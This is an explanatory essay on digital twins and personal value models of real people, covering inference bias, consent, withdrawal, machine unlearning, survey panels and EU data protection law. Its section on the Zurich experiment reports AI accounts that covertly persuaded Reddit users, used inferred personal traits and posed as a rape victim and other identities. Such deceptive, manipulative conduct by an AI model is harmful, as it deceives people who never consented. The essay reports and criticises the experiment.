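The errors also affect some people more than others. In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men but only half of the women. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Its explanations showed that it associated technical subjects with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and contemporary interests with youth. It recognised only about half of the Pakistanis and often mistook the others for Americans or Britons. Zaman and Garimella conclude that the model takes away the privacy of people who fit its assumptions and misdescribes those who don't.

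Checking an inference against another company's model may not help, because two companies that use the same language model will probably make the same mistake. Larger models may not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues found that errors about the attitudes of religious and ethnic groups persisted in the larger open-weight models they tested.

### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich have used inferred traits to try to persuade people who had not agreed to take part. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

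According to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the software assigned posts at random to three groups. In the generic group, the language models received only the post. In the personalised group, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The third group used a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software drafted 16 replies and a language model chose one in a knockout tournament. The account posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

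Personalised comments won a delta 18.0% of the time, generic ones 16.8% and those from the fine-tuned model 9.0%, compared with 2.7% for ordinary users. The analysis covered only 478 posts, so the gap of about one percentage point between personalised and generic comments could easily be chance. The AI comments were persuasive, but the experiment found no clear evidence that using inferred traits made them more so.

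Such traits could still help a persuader. The summary doesn't report how accurate the inferences were, and wrong ones would have weakened any effect. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) cites an earlier randomised trial in which a language model with personal information changed people's minds more than human debaters did. Its advantage was smaller without that information.

Jaidka and Ahmed also analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release, and found that 46% referred to somebody's identity. This figure overstates the use of inferred traits because it includes general mentions of groups such as teenagers or American tourists. The archive also doesn't show which comments were personalised. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts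 on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

The moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that telling users would have made the study unfeasible, that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers told the language model in a prompt that the users had given informed consent, which they had not.

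The university's ethics commission had seen the plan in April 2024 as one of four proposed tests, and Swissinfo describes confusion afterwards over who was responsible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports the university saying that it was investigating and that the results would not be published.

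Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, objected to the deception and the lack of consent. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University feared users would stop trusting that they were talking to people. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first, and that this team had acted wrongly by manipulating members "rather than simply observing data".

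A line drawn there does not restrict the inference itself. A researcher could infer the ethnicity and politics of everyone on the forum without contacting any of them, and still not cross it. Yet the posters did not agree to have their ethnic origin catalogued when they invited people to challenge their opinions.

A personal value model would also let a persuader do more than the Zurich team, which had a general language model choose among the 16 drafts. Someone with Nuala's transcript could use a model of Nuala to choose, and she would see only the argument most likely to work on her. The Zurich results don't show whether this would succeed, but trying it would take very little effort, and she wouldn't know it had happened.

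### People who never took part

Park and colleagues' interview script has questions about who lives in the participant's home (even temporarily), how the children spend a school day, and whether a loved one's health has been a problem. Two hours of answers can describe a household fairly well, though only the participant has signed a consent form.

Nuala's model can repeat what she said about her brother's arrest, and it can also generate new claims about him. If someone asked it whether he drinks or would repay a loan, it would probably produce an answer. Replacing Nuala's name doesn't hide him from anyone who recognises her.

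The university could also ask the brother for consent. That might work for a husband in the next room, but asking the brother would reveal that Nuala had talked about the arrest. And if relatives had a veto, a violent former husband could stop a woman from describing her own marriage. People have generally been free to talk about their families, and the story of that night is hers too. Removing it could make the model worse at predicting what she thinks of the guards.

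It seems more reasonable to let Nuala tell the story and limit what others may do with it. A transcript contains one account of her brother, which he could at least dispute, but a model will produce a new claim about him whenever somebody asks. The university could allow questions about Nuala's own opinions and forbid questions about other people.

People who don't take part are harder to protect. Suppose the mobile librarian in the next county refused, and the university fine-tuned a model on everyone else's answers and then gave it her demographic profile. In Park and colleagues' study, a model trained and used this way got only about four more answers right in 150 than it would have by predicting the most common answer for everyone. She would therefore lose little privacy, as long as nobody knew more about her than her demographic profile.

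She loses more if a survey company already holds a detailed record of her. When a model could read a person's interview and survey answers, training it on other participants added about nine correct answers in 150. The volunteers' data would make her own record more revealing, and her refusal wouldn't prevent it. If one volunteer later withdrew, the model would hardly change. Differential privacy wouldn't help her either, because it hides each participant's contribution but leaves the general pattern for anyone to use. Avoiding studies altogether wouldn't protect her, because language models have already learned many such patterns from the web.

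Individual consent can't cover someone whose private facts are inferred from other people's data, and it's doubtful that it should. Doctors learned from the people they studied that smoking causes lung cancer, and an insurer can now apply that finding to a smoker who was never in any study. Few people think smokers should have been able to veto the research. The objection is to using a general pattern to work out a private fact about a particular person and then acting on it.

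Whoever holds the model can control that step, whether it concerns a participant, a relative or a stranger. For chat histories, Zaman and Garimella recommend restricted access, contracts that forbid profiling, and repeated tests of what a model can infer from the text. Nuala's university could set similar terms for researchers who use its models and log every question they ask, which would at least show whether anyone had asked about her brother.

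## Can people consent to being modelled, and withdraw?

People can consent to being modelled by a builder they know about, for a stated purpose, but nobody can tell them everything a later model will infer from their record. They can withdraw almost completely while the record stays in one place. Withdrawal becomes harder once a shared model has been trained on the record, and nearly impossible once strangers have downloaded that model.

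### What survey organisations promise

Nuala has probably answered surveys before, and the organisations that ran them will have made much the same promises each time, to keep her answers confidential, publish only totals and use the answers for the purpose they named. In a privacy notice for a British government survey, Ipsos UK (2026) promises to delete identifiable data once the research no longer needs them. In an earlier version, it promised to hold answers "in strict confidence" and let people withdraw their consent at any time. In its *Privacy notice and consent form for Reform in Action*, the Cabinet Office promises to anonymise any quotes it publishes, delete personal records after 12 months and keep only "anonymised and statistical data".

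These promises suit a pollster who wants to know what share of a county supports a new road and has no use for Nuala's form after counting it. But a personal value model needs her answers kept together for as long as anyone uses it. Its owner can still hide her name and publish only totals across a thousand models. The promise about purpose is harder to keep, because the model is valuable mainly for answering questions nobody had thought of when Nuala filled in the form.

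### Professional codes

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) revised its rules in June 2026, citing the growing use of AI as a main reason (AAPOR, 2026). Under its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), people decide freely whether to take part, answer any particular question or withdraw. Researchers must tell them honestly how they will use identifiable data. Without permission, researchers may not disclose anything that could identify a participant, and they must now consider what readily available AI tools can do. AI agents have already traced some interviewees from redacted transcripts, so a member could hardly publish life stories like Nuala's without her explicit permission.

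The code also covers digital twins, mainly to protect people who read the results. Researchers must label AI-generated answers and describe how they produced them, and they may not call the result a poll or a survey. A twin doesn't count as a participant. Nuala can refuse to tell an interviewer how she voted, but the code gives her no right to stop her twin from answering. The code doesn't specifically require researchers to ask her before building the twin, though their duty to be honest about how data will be used probably includes telling her.

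ICC/ESOMAR (2025), the joint code of the International Chamber of Commerce and Esomar, has more detailed rules on reuse. More than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognise the code. A company that wants to reuse personal data needs clear grounds, and the new use must fit the purpose for which the data was first collected. The company must also respect any exclusions made at that time and any later request from an individual not to use their data for other purposes.

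The code requires separate consent for what it calls non-research activity, which means trying to change the opinions or behaviour of the person whose data the researcher holds. A company could therefore test a leaflet on Nuala's model as research, but would have to ask her again before using the model to choose which advertisement to send her. This is a sensible distinction, but it doesn't protect her neighbours, because the definition covers only the person whose data the company collected or analysed.

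The code's definition of a "synthetic persona" is wide enough to include a personal value model. Researchers must tell clients when they use one, and respondents when one is interviewing them. As with AAPOR, the person a persona copies has to rely on the general duty to explain how personal data will be used. *IA's Code In Action*, from the Insights Association, an American trade body, similarly applies the association's existing rules on consent and privacy to AI participants built from real interviews or surveys.

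The weakest part of the ICC/ESOMAR code is its rule on withdrawal. People may leave at any time, but the researcher has to delete their data only if this is "technically and operationally feasible" and doesn't compromise results already collected or analysed. A firm that has mixed Nuala's answers into a shared model could argue that deletion isn't feasible, even though the firm chose the design that prevents it.

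### Broad consent

American ethics boards work mostly from the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with people. Since its 2018 revision, it has allowed broad consent, which is agreement to a range of future uses not yet specified. The consent form must describe the kinds of research that might follow, the data, the types of institution that might receive them, and how long researchers may keep and use them. It must also warn people that they may never be told about particular studies, including some they would have refused. If someone refuses broad consent, an ethics board can't later waive consent for researchers to store or reuse that person's identifiable data.

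That protection ends when the data stop being identifiable. If researchers receive information and can't readily tell whose it is, the Common Rule doesn't treat their work as research on human subjects. Ordinary consent forms for identifiable data must therefore state whether the team might remove identifiers and reuse the rest without asking again. Whether a researcher can "readily" identify someone depends on the tools available. A transcript that seemed unidentifiable in 2018 may be identifiable now that a search costs a few dollars. The rule requires federal agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years.

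Broad consent saves a university from contacting a thousand people before each new project. But it works only if the description lets people imagine what they are agreeing to. Someone who agrees to "future research on social attitudes" would expect another researcher to count her answers, but probably not to build a program that answers in her place. A consent form that covers personal value models should therefore describe them.

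### The Stanford procedure

Participants in Park and colleagues' study first signed up on the team's website and read about the study's goals, benefits and risks. The consent form warned them about leaks and later inferences, and that other researchers might get both the data and the simulations, strictly for academic purposes.

The team has promised to honour removal requests for 25 years, to tell participants about significant changes in the models' capabilities that may affect their privacy, and to reassess the risks when necessary. The promise to tell participants is unusual and valuable, because a right to withdraw is of little use to someone who doesn't know the risk has grown.

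Participants gave their consent in 2024. The team has since put their interviews in a newer model's prompts and fine-tuned another model on them, although the study's original registered plan did not include fine-tuning. The consent still covered this work because it described a kind of use, not a particular program. Nuala might be content with that, or she might feel that training a model on her is different from showing her transcript to one. Notice before the fine-tuning began would have let her choose.

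Another weakness is that participants consented before the interview, when they didn't yet know what the follow-up questions would lead them to say. Nuala hadn't planned to talk about her brother's arrest. The university could show her the transcript a few days later, let her delete passages and then ask her to confirm her consent. This would take little work compared with the interview.

Dropping out is also different from withdrawing. The recruitment firm counted 1,458 people who finished the first round, which included the interview, and 1,052 who finished the second. Park and colleagues compared those who left with those who stayed, so they evidently kept data on both groups. This is normal practice and helps detect a skewed sample. But someone who ignores the second invitation may assume that the team has deleted her interview, so the consent form should explain that dropping out does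 not delete it.

The 25-year limit matters most to younger participants. The youngest were 18, so the promise will expire when they are in their early forties, when much of their careers will still be ahead of them and their life stories will be just as identifiable.

Members of the team have since co-founded two companies that sell simulations, Simile and Prior Foundry. They state that nobody has used or will use the interviews, or the simulations built from them, commercially. The university's custody of the files helps, because the founders can't simply take them to their companies.

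The consent restricts use of the data, but anyone can use what the team learned from them. Park and colleagues have published the code for their interviewer, and any company can now collect its own interviews with more confidence that the method will work. Similarly, people who join a drug trial don't control what the company learns from it. Still, a participant who dislikes the idea of selling simulated people might have refused in 2024 if she had known what would follow. The team couldn't have told her about companies that didn't exist yet, but a consent form could warn that researchers may later profit from the method.

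### The dispute over Anthropic's interviews

Anthropic, by contrast, publicly released the raw transcripts of its interviews about AI at work. By its account, participants had agreed to this, and the company had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. Li, who traced several of the scientists interviewed, thought participants might still have expected anonymity. In the script for the general workforce, the AI interviewer assured people that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

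Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release, attached examples, and asked the company to take down or temporarily hide the dataset. Li also asked it to explain the risk to participants and ask for their consent again. The company's privacy team and the dataset's main contact replied that participants had already consented to the release. Anthropic changed the dataset's description to make clear that this consent covered raw transcripts, and had done nothing more by 8 January 2026.

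Consent to publish a raw transcript is about as broad a permission as a researcher can get, and if the form was clear, Anthropic had a good case that it stayed within that permission. But the advice about identifying information was hard to follow. The interviewer asked scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output, and a full answer revealed a lot. Few could have known which details an AI agent could match to a publication. The reassurance in the script can only have made people less careful, though it comes from the workforce interviews, and the scientists Li traced may not have heard it.

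Refusing Li's second request seems hard to justify. If participants understood the risk, most would presumably have confirmed their consent, and if they didn't understand it, Anthropic needed to know. Asking would have been most useful in the first few days, before many people had downloaded the files. Open release did have a benefit, though. Researchers learned much of what they now know about tracing interviewees from these transcripts, and they could not have done so if Anthropic had kept the data to itself.

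Anthropic has since begun inviting Claude users to further interviews through a pop-up, and says in its FAQ that published findings may include "anonymized responses". Participants might reasonably take "anonymized" as a promise that nobody can identify them, so it would be better for the company to tell them what it will remove and what might remain.

### Reusing survey panels

Survey companies can build personal value models without recruiting anyone, because they already hold years of answers from their panels. The British polling company YouGov has launched Parallax, a product that sells answers from digital twins of its panel members. According to YouGov, each twin corresponds to one real person on a panel of more than 30 million, and another firm, OriginalVoices, supplies the technology. YouGov's *Global Reality Report* (2026) describes a persistent record for each panellist that in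 some cases goes back 25 years. Some panellists may therefore have given answers long before they could have expected them to be used to build a digital twin.

YouGov's product page invites clients to "Put real people into your AI". The company offers the twins to clients' AI agents over the internet, as a source of examples for evaluating and training models, and as a guide for writing advertisements. The page and its FAQ explain how clients can check a twin against the person it copies, but don't mention asking that person's permission. Panel members may learn about the twins elsewhere. *Our approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which YouGov addresses to clients, states that the company tells panel members about its use of AI through their contract, its privacy notice and, where appropriate, notices shown at the time. It also assures clients that YouGov won't let anyone train underlying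 AI models on clients' data.

YouGov does ask for separate consent to some other activities. Members who share records of purchases or viewing go through a double opt-in, according to a presentation by McDonnell and Axe-Browne (2026), who work for the company. YouGov also tells members, on its help page *AI-powered interviews*, that they can skip chatbot interviews and still take ordinary surveys. A similar choice about twins would be easy to explain.

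Ipsos, another large survey company, mentions twins to its panel members in a list of suppliers, but few people read such lists. Ipsos (2025) says there that it uses AI companies, generally based in the United States, for tasks including "creation of synthetic data and digital twins". In its panel privacy policy, Ipsos (2026) promises to anonymise or de-identify survey answers after 12 months. This protects members only if the rule also covers their twins, because a twin that still contained last year's answers would keep those answers linked to one another.

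The best argument for reusing panel members' answers without asking them again is that the purpose hasn't changed. They agreed to market and opinion research, and a digital twin that answers questions about breakfast cereal serves the same purpose as a survey on the subject. Pew's test of digital twins was even closer to the original purpose, since it reused panel members' answers to find out whether the method could estimate public opinion.

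The argument that the old consent covers twins is less convincing for a product like Parallax. A panel member decides survey by survey whether to take part, and gets points for doing so. Her twin answers whatever it is asked, and she may not know about the questions. Supplying examples to train a client's AI is also further from opinion research than most members would expect. A company could reasonably treat tests of survey methods as covered by the old consent, but ask members before it sells access to their twins.

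YouGov's validation study suggests that asking people for consent would be practical. According to an automated summary of its announcement on the news service Investegate, YouGov tested 1,008 twins against the people behind them, and reached 693 of those people (69%) within 48 hours. Three-quarters of these panellists agreed that their twin's open answers described their views. If YouGov can show people their twins' answers to test a product, it can also do so before selling the product, and leave out the twins of anyone who objects.

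The Labour MP Chi Onwurah has introduced the *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) in the UK Parliament. The bill would deal with people's rights over how digital twin software uses their personal data.

### Modelling people from public material

Some people are modelled without joining a study or a panel. For *InterviewSim*, a team at Salesforce collected public interviews with 1,000 well-known people, averaging 11.5 hours per person, nearly six times as much as Nuala gave. An ethics board reviewed the study, which relied on the interviews being public. The paper acknowledges that collecting them in one place creates risks beyond those of ordinary viewing, and that the people simulated get no direct benefit but may be harmed if the simulation is inaccurate. It cites Cambridge Analytica, which used psychological data from Facebook for political targeting.

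The team therefore withheld the transcripts, the links, the trained models and the list of names. These are good precautions against misuse, but they also prevent the thousand people from finding out that they are included, so none of them can object. The team could solve this by letting people ask privately whether it has a model of them.

Public figures at least chose to speak in public, but researchers have also modelled ordinary social media users. For *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) collected 17.8 million English and 185,000 German replies to politicians on X, formerly Twitter, from the first half of 2023. They kept the most active users and trained a small Llama model to reply as those users would. They wanted to test changes to a social network without experimenting on real people. The paper raises informed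 consent as a concern about such simulations, but its account of the data describes filtering the replies and doesn't mention contacting the people who wrote them.

Münker and colleagues also planned to release the datasets. If a user deletes a reply from X, the copy in the dataset remains, and so does whatever the model learned from it. The replies are about politics, so they often reveal political opinions, which European law gives special protection.

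For data collected by observation, the ICC/ESOMAR code requires consent where possible. Where it isn't possible, the researcher needs a lawful ground and must remove identifying features as soon as practicable. This rule seems about right for studies of general patterns, since nobody could ask the writers of 17.8 million replies. It's a weaker justification for imitating one user, because a researcher could usually send that user a short message. Young would add that the right to read someone's posts doesn't include the right to simulate that person.

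*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses both approaches. The team built simulated programmers from 89 recorded sessions in existing datasets, copying each person down to their punctuation, and used them to test AI coding assistants. For another experiment, 16 programmers supplied their own sessions and read how their simulated selves would have dealt with three assistants. Fourteen changed their ranking of the assistants afterwards. These volunteers knew they were being simulated, could judge whether the simulation resembled them, and got something useful from it.

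### Would people agree if someone asked?

There is little evidence on this. The nearest survey comes from First Insight, a company that sells consumer research to retailers. Chain Store Age's *Customers want to provide real input, not simulated feedback* reports that 48% of respondents had never heard of a digital twin. After reading a definition, 69% said they would trust a retailer less if it relied on twins "instead of real customer feedback". The question is leading, and the firm has a commercial interest in real feedback. The question also measures trust in retailers rather than willingness to have a twin.

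Payment evidently persuades some people to take part. Park and colleagues paid $60 for the first round, $30 for the second and up to $10 more in each round for the economic games, and over a thousand people accepted the warnings on the form. The study doesn't report how many people read the warnings and left.

A useful survey would vary the kind of model people are asked to consent to. It could ask some people about a university that simulates their views on housing, others about a company that sells a model of them to advertisers, and others about a model built from their private messages. It could also let half of them question their own model before answering. If refusals depended mostly on who uses the model, one broad consent form would not let people make the choice they care about most.

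Asking people for consent again before each use can also cause some to drop out. In Park and colleagues' study, 72% of the people who finished the first round completed the second two weeks later, even though they were paid. If the same share stayed after each new request, only about 19% would remain after five requests (0.72^5). Agreeing to a new use takes less time than repeating a long questionnaire, so the loss would be smaller, but those who stayed might differ from those who left. A reasonable compromise is to notify people about new studies of the kind they agreed to, with an easy way to leave, and to require new consent for commercial use, public release or letting the model act for them.

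### What the holder can delete

Suppose Nuala withdraws five years after her interview. What the university can do for her depends on where her data have gone.

| Where the data are | How to remove them | What Nuala can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The university's own files | Delete every version | Complete removal, if the university knows where they all are |
| An AI company's logs | Wait or ask for deletion | The company's contract |
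| An adapter trained only on her | Delete the file | Complete removal of that copy |
| A model trained on many people | Retrain it without her | Complete removal of her contribution |
| The same model, without retraining | Adjust the weights | Less influence, usually without proof |
| Approved researchers' computers | Enforce the agreement | The researchers' word |
| Public downloads | Take down the page | Fewer new copies |

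Even the first row takes some work. Besides the recording and transcript, the university may have the interviewer's notes, a bullet-point summary, a search index and backups. It also has the model's output. Park and colleagues simulated each person in five ways, and with 150 scored survey questions that makes at least 750 simulated answers per participant. If the university deletes the transcript but keeps those answers, it still has a fairly detailed picture of what Nuala probably thinks.

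Published results are easier to deal with. The ICC/ESOMAR code lets researchers refuse deletion that would compromise results they have already analysed, but removing Nuala from 1,052 participants would change the reported accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The university can delete her record and leave the published figure unchanged. Other scientists could then no longer reproduce the figure exactly, but that is a fairly small loss unless many people withdraw.

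### Removing a person from a trained model

If the university has trained a separate adapter for Nuala, it can delete that adapter and leave the base model unchanged. A shared adapter contains traces of everyone. In one *InterviewSim* test, separate adapters also imitated people better. They contradicted the known facts in 16.6% of answers, against 18.2% for one adapter trained on all 1,000 people, and matched personalities more closely. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the separate adapters went through their training data three times and the shared one only once. Still, separate adapters make withdrawal easier without an obvious loss of accuracy.

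The surest way to remove her from a shared model is to train it again without her, which in Park and colleagues' study would mean retraining four of the five versions. A builder can reduce the work by dividing participants into *G* groups, training one adapter on each and combining their predictions. When *k* randomly chosen people withdraw together, the expected number of adapters to retrain is

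*G* × (1 − (1 − 1/*G*)^*k*)

With 20 groups, one withdrawal affects one adapter, and ten withdrawals affect about eight. But each adapter learns from only about 53 people, so its predictions will probably be worse.

Machine unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished weights. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining without Nuala's data would, and approximate if the probabilities are only close. Researchers can prove how close they are for some simple statistical models. For a large language model, they usually have to test the result, for example by checking whether the adjusted model still predicts Nuala's answers better than a model that never saw them. A test that finds no trace of her data may have missed one that a better test would find.

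If the university trained the model with differential privacy, it is already close to a model trained without Nuala. But the guarantee weakens as more people withdraw. Ignoring the small failure term *δ*, a privacy budget of *ε* for one person becomes *kε* for *k* people, so ten withdrawals turn a strict budget of 1 into a budget of 10, which guarantees almost nothing. After many withdrawals, the university would still have to retrain the model.

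None of these methods prevents a model trained on the other 1,051 people from estimating Nuala's views if someone gives it her record. Withdrawal removes what she contributed, but she may have wanted to stop people from simulating her. To stop them, the university must delete her record and forbid anyone to rebuild the model from other sources.

### Recalling copies

No technical method can recall a file from someone else's computer. A university that shares data with approved researchers, as Stanford does, can require each of them to delete a withdrawn person's row and confirm it in writing, but it can't check every laptop and backup. It has more control if researchers log in to its own server and take away only totals, because there is then only one copy to delete. This is slightly less convenient for the researchers.

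Once data are public, they cannot be fully withdrawn. Twin-2K-500 is an open dataset for building digital twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions, and *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that people have downloaded it thousands of times. If a participant now wanted to withdraw, the publishers could remove that person's row from their page, but anyone who already had the file could keep running the twin. Anyone who already had a copy of Anthropic's transcripts could likewise keep using them.

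A consent form should therefore tell people when they will no longer be able to withdraw completely. Nuala's university could promise to delete all her data if she withdraws before it first shares her record or trains a shared model on it. It could also write to her a month before that happens and explain what it will still be able to remove afterwards.

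## What does data protection law require?

European law places demanding duties on anyone who builds a model of a living person, and those duties cover what the model infers about the person as well as the transcript. The duties become uncertain once a person's data has been used to train a model on many people's data, and nobody has settled how to correct a model that misstates someone's views. The GDPR does not mention personal value models, so a lawyer advising Nuala's university would have to work from its general rules and from court rulings about exam scripts, bank creditors and pharmacy orders.

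### A legal ground for each kind of data

The university needs a legal ground before it records anything Nuala says. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six, and a public university would normally choose between Nuala's consent and its public task, which includes research. A survey company would choose between consent and its legitimate interests. To rely on those interests, it must show that it needs the data for a lawful aim and that the person's own interests don't outweigh that aim. People's reasonable expectations matter a lot in that comparison, which is a problem for a company that builds twins from old survey answers, because the people who gave those answers may not have expected this use.

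A university may ask Nuala to sign a consent form because its ethics board wants one, even though its legal ground for using her data is its public task, not her consent. The legal ground affects what she can do if she changes her mind. If it is consent, she can withdraw it as easily as she gave it, and the university must stop using her data, though its earlier work remains lawful. If it is the public task, she can only object, and the university may be able to carry on. The university must tell her at the start which ground it relies on.

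The university needs a further justification to use data about her religion, union membership and depression. Article 9 forbids the use of such special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. The safest exception for a model like hers is explicit consent, an express statement that she agrees to this use of this data. The rule applies even if most of the interview is harmless. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that when an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data in one block and can't separate them, the ban applies to the whole block. A life-story interview is usually such a block, because nobody knows in advance when a sensitive topic will come up.

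Another exception covers research, but only where EU or national law provides for it and includes safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 does both, so Nuala's university could in principle use data about her religion without her explicit consent. Relying on this exception would be unwise, since the university has to ask her for an interview anyway and could ask for her consent at the same time.

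Builders who work from public posts may point to the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public". The Court read this exception narrowly in *Schrems v Meta* (2024). The privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this didn't entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, gathered elsewhere, to target advertising at him. By the same reasoning, someone who posts openly about politics has probably not made their religion public, even if others can infer it.

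Nuala can't consent on behalf of her brother. Article 10 of the GDPR restricts data about criminal convictions and offences, and the Court has applied it to information about investigations and trials even when no conviction followed. It probably covers an arrest too, so the university needs authorisation in national law to keep that passage. By default, the university must also tell the brother within a month that it holds information about him and where it came from. Researchers may skip this notice if giving it would take disproportionate effort or seriously damage the study. Nuala would then avoid an awkward conversation, but her brother wouldn't know that he has legal rights he can use.

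### Purpose, research and quantity

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule requires a holder to collect data for specified purposes and not to use them later in a way incompatible with those purposes. Even a modest reuse can raise the question of whether it is compatible. Wang and colleagues note that survey researchers collect demographic details to weight samples and define groups, so putting those details in a prompt is a further use, even when the model runs on the organisation's own computers.

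The GDPR makes generous allowances for researchers. It presumes that reusing data for scientific research is compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, as long as there are proper safeguards, and it lets researchers keep data for longer. One recital (an explanatory note printed before the articles) also accepts consent to an area of research when nobody can yet specify the exact project. This resembles broad consent under the American Common Rule.

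Much therefore depends on what counts as research. The recitals interpret the term broadly, including applied and privately funded work, but *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) notes that no EU law defines research in its operative provisions. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a definition in November 2025. National governments removed it from their first counter-draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. Under the present text, Pew's test of whether digital twins can estimate public opinion looks like research, while selling subscriptions to the twins looks more like offering a product, even if some subscribers are scientists.

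The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires data to be "adequate" as well as limited to what is necessary, so a record can contain too little data. A university that relied on a model's answers about Nuala would have trouble showing that a bare demographic profile was adequate. The Court also held in *Schrems* that a platform may not use all the data it holds about someone for advertising without any limit on the time or type of data. That ruling could affect a survey company that uses twins built from 25 years of answers to advise advertisers.

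The AI company that hosts the language model also has duties. If it only runs the model on the university's instructions, it is a processor and needs a contract that binds it to those instructions. If it also keeps Nuala's transcript to improve its own products, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal ground. Before the first interview, the university should settle which of these applies, and it will almost certainly have to carry out an impact assessment, a written study of the risks to participants.

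### Are opinions and guesses personal data?

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. In *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments on them were both personal data. It explained that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and that such information includes opinions and assessments as well as facts.

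The Court went further in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), holding that a personal opinion, as an expression of someone's thinking, is necessarily linked to that person, so nobody has to examine its content, purpose or effect to establish the link. On this basis, everything Nuala tells the interviewer about strikes or zoning relates to her.

A model's guess about Nuala's opinion doesn't express her thinking, so that shortcut doesn't apply. But the guess is about her, someone produced it to find out what she thinks, and it could affect how others treat her. Any one of these links would be enough under *Nowak*, even if the guess is wrong.

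To contest this, a company might cite an older ruling, *YS* (2014). The Court held that a Dutch official's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself personal data, although the facts in it were. The company could perhaps use the ruling to withhold the model's chain of reasoning, but it would struggle much more to describe the finished answer, "Nuala would vote no", as legal analysis.

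### When pseudonymised data stop being personal

*EDPS v SRB* also settled part of a long argument about data without names. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of Spain's Banco Popular. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultants Deloitte. Deloitte never received the list that matched codes to names. Several commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would get their comments.

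The Court held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments were personal data for the Board, which had the list. They might not be personal data for a recipient that had no means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify the writers. That test takes account of cost, time and the available technology. However, an organisation must disclose the recipients of people's data when it collects the data, and this duty depends on whether the organisation itself can identify those people. The Board should therefore have told the commenters about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

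Under this test, the same file can be personal data for one holder but not for another. Nuala's transcript is clearly personal data for her university, which keeps the list of names. It is probably also personal data for an outside researcher who doesn't have the list, because the details left in the transcript point to her and an AI agent can cheaply search for a match.

It is less clear whether questionnaire answers are personal data in a recipient's hands, because the recipient needs outside information to find out whose they are, even when they are unique in the file. A contract that forbids re-identification supports the case that they are not, but it may not be enough. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court disregarded means of identification that the law prohibits or that would take disproportionate effort, and a promise between two universities is weaker than a legal prohibition.

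As under the Common Rule, better search tools can make an unchanged file identifiable, and the researcher then takes on all the duties that come with personal data.

### The proposal to change the definition

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would have added three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as Millendorf explains in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Under the added text, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't itself identify the person, even if someone else could. The information also would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient might identify the person.

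IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the Commission said it was taking account of *EDPS v SRB*. But the part of the Commission's text about later recipients went beyond the case law. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court had held that data can indirectly become personal for a company that passes them to someone able to identify the people concerned. Under the Commission's text, if an institute that couldn't identify Nuala published her coded answers and a neighbour recognised her, the institute could have argued that it had never held personal data.

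The Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, supported much of the package but opposed this change, as GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification* describes. White quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warning that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, largely agreed, and their drafts left out the new definition from February 2026 onward. In comments collected in the Council's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France and Poland welcomed the deletion, though Poland remained open to addressing the issue another way.

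The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. White reports that this position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations on the final text can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position, and it had none when White wrote the next day. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The 2016 definition therefore still applies to Nuala in December 2026.

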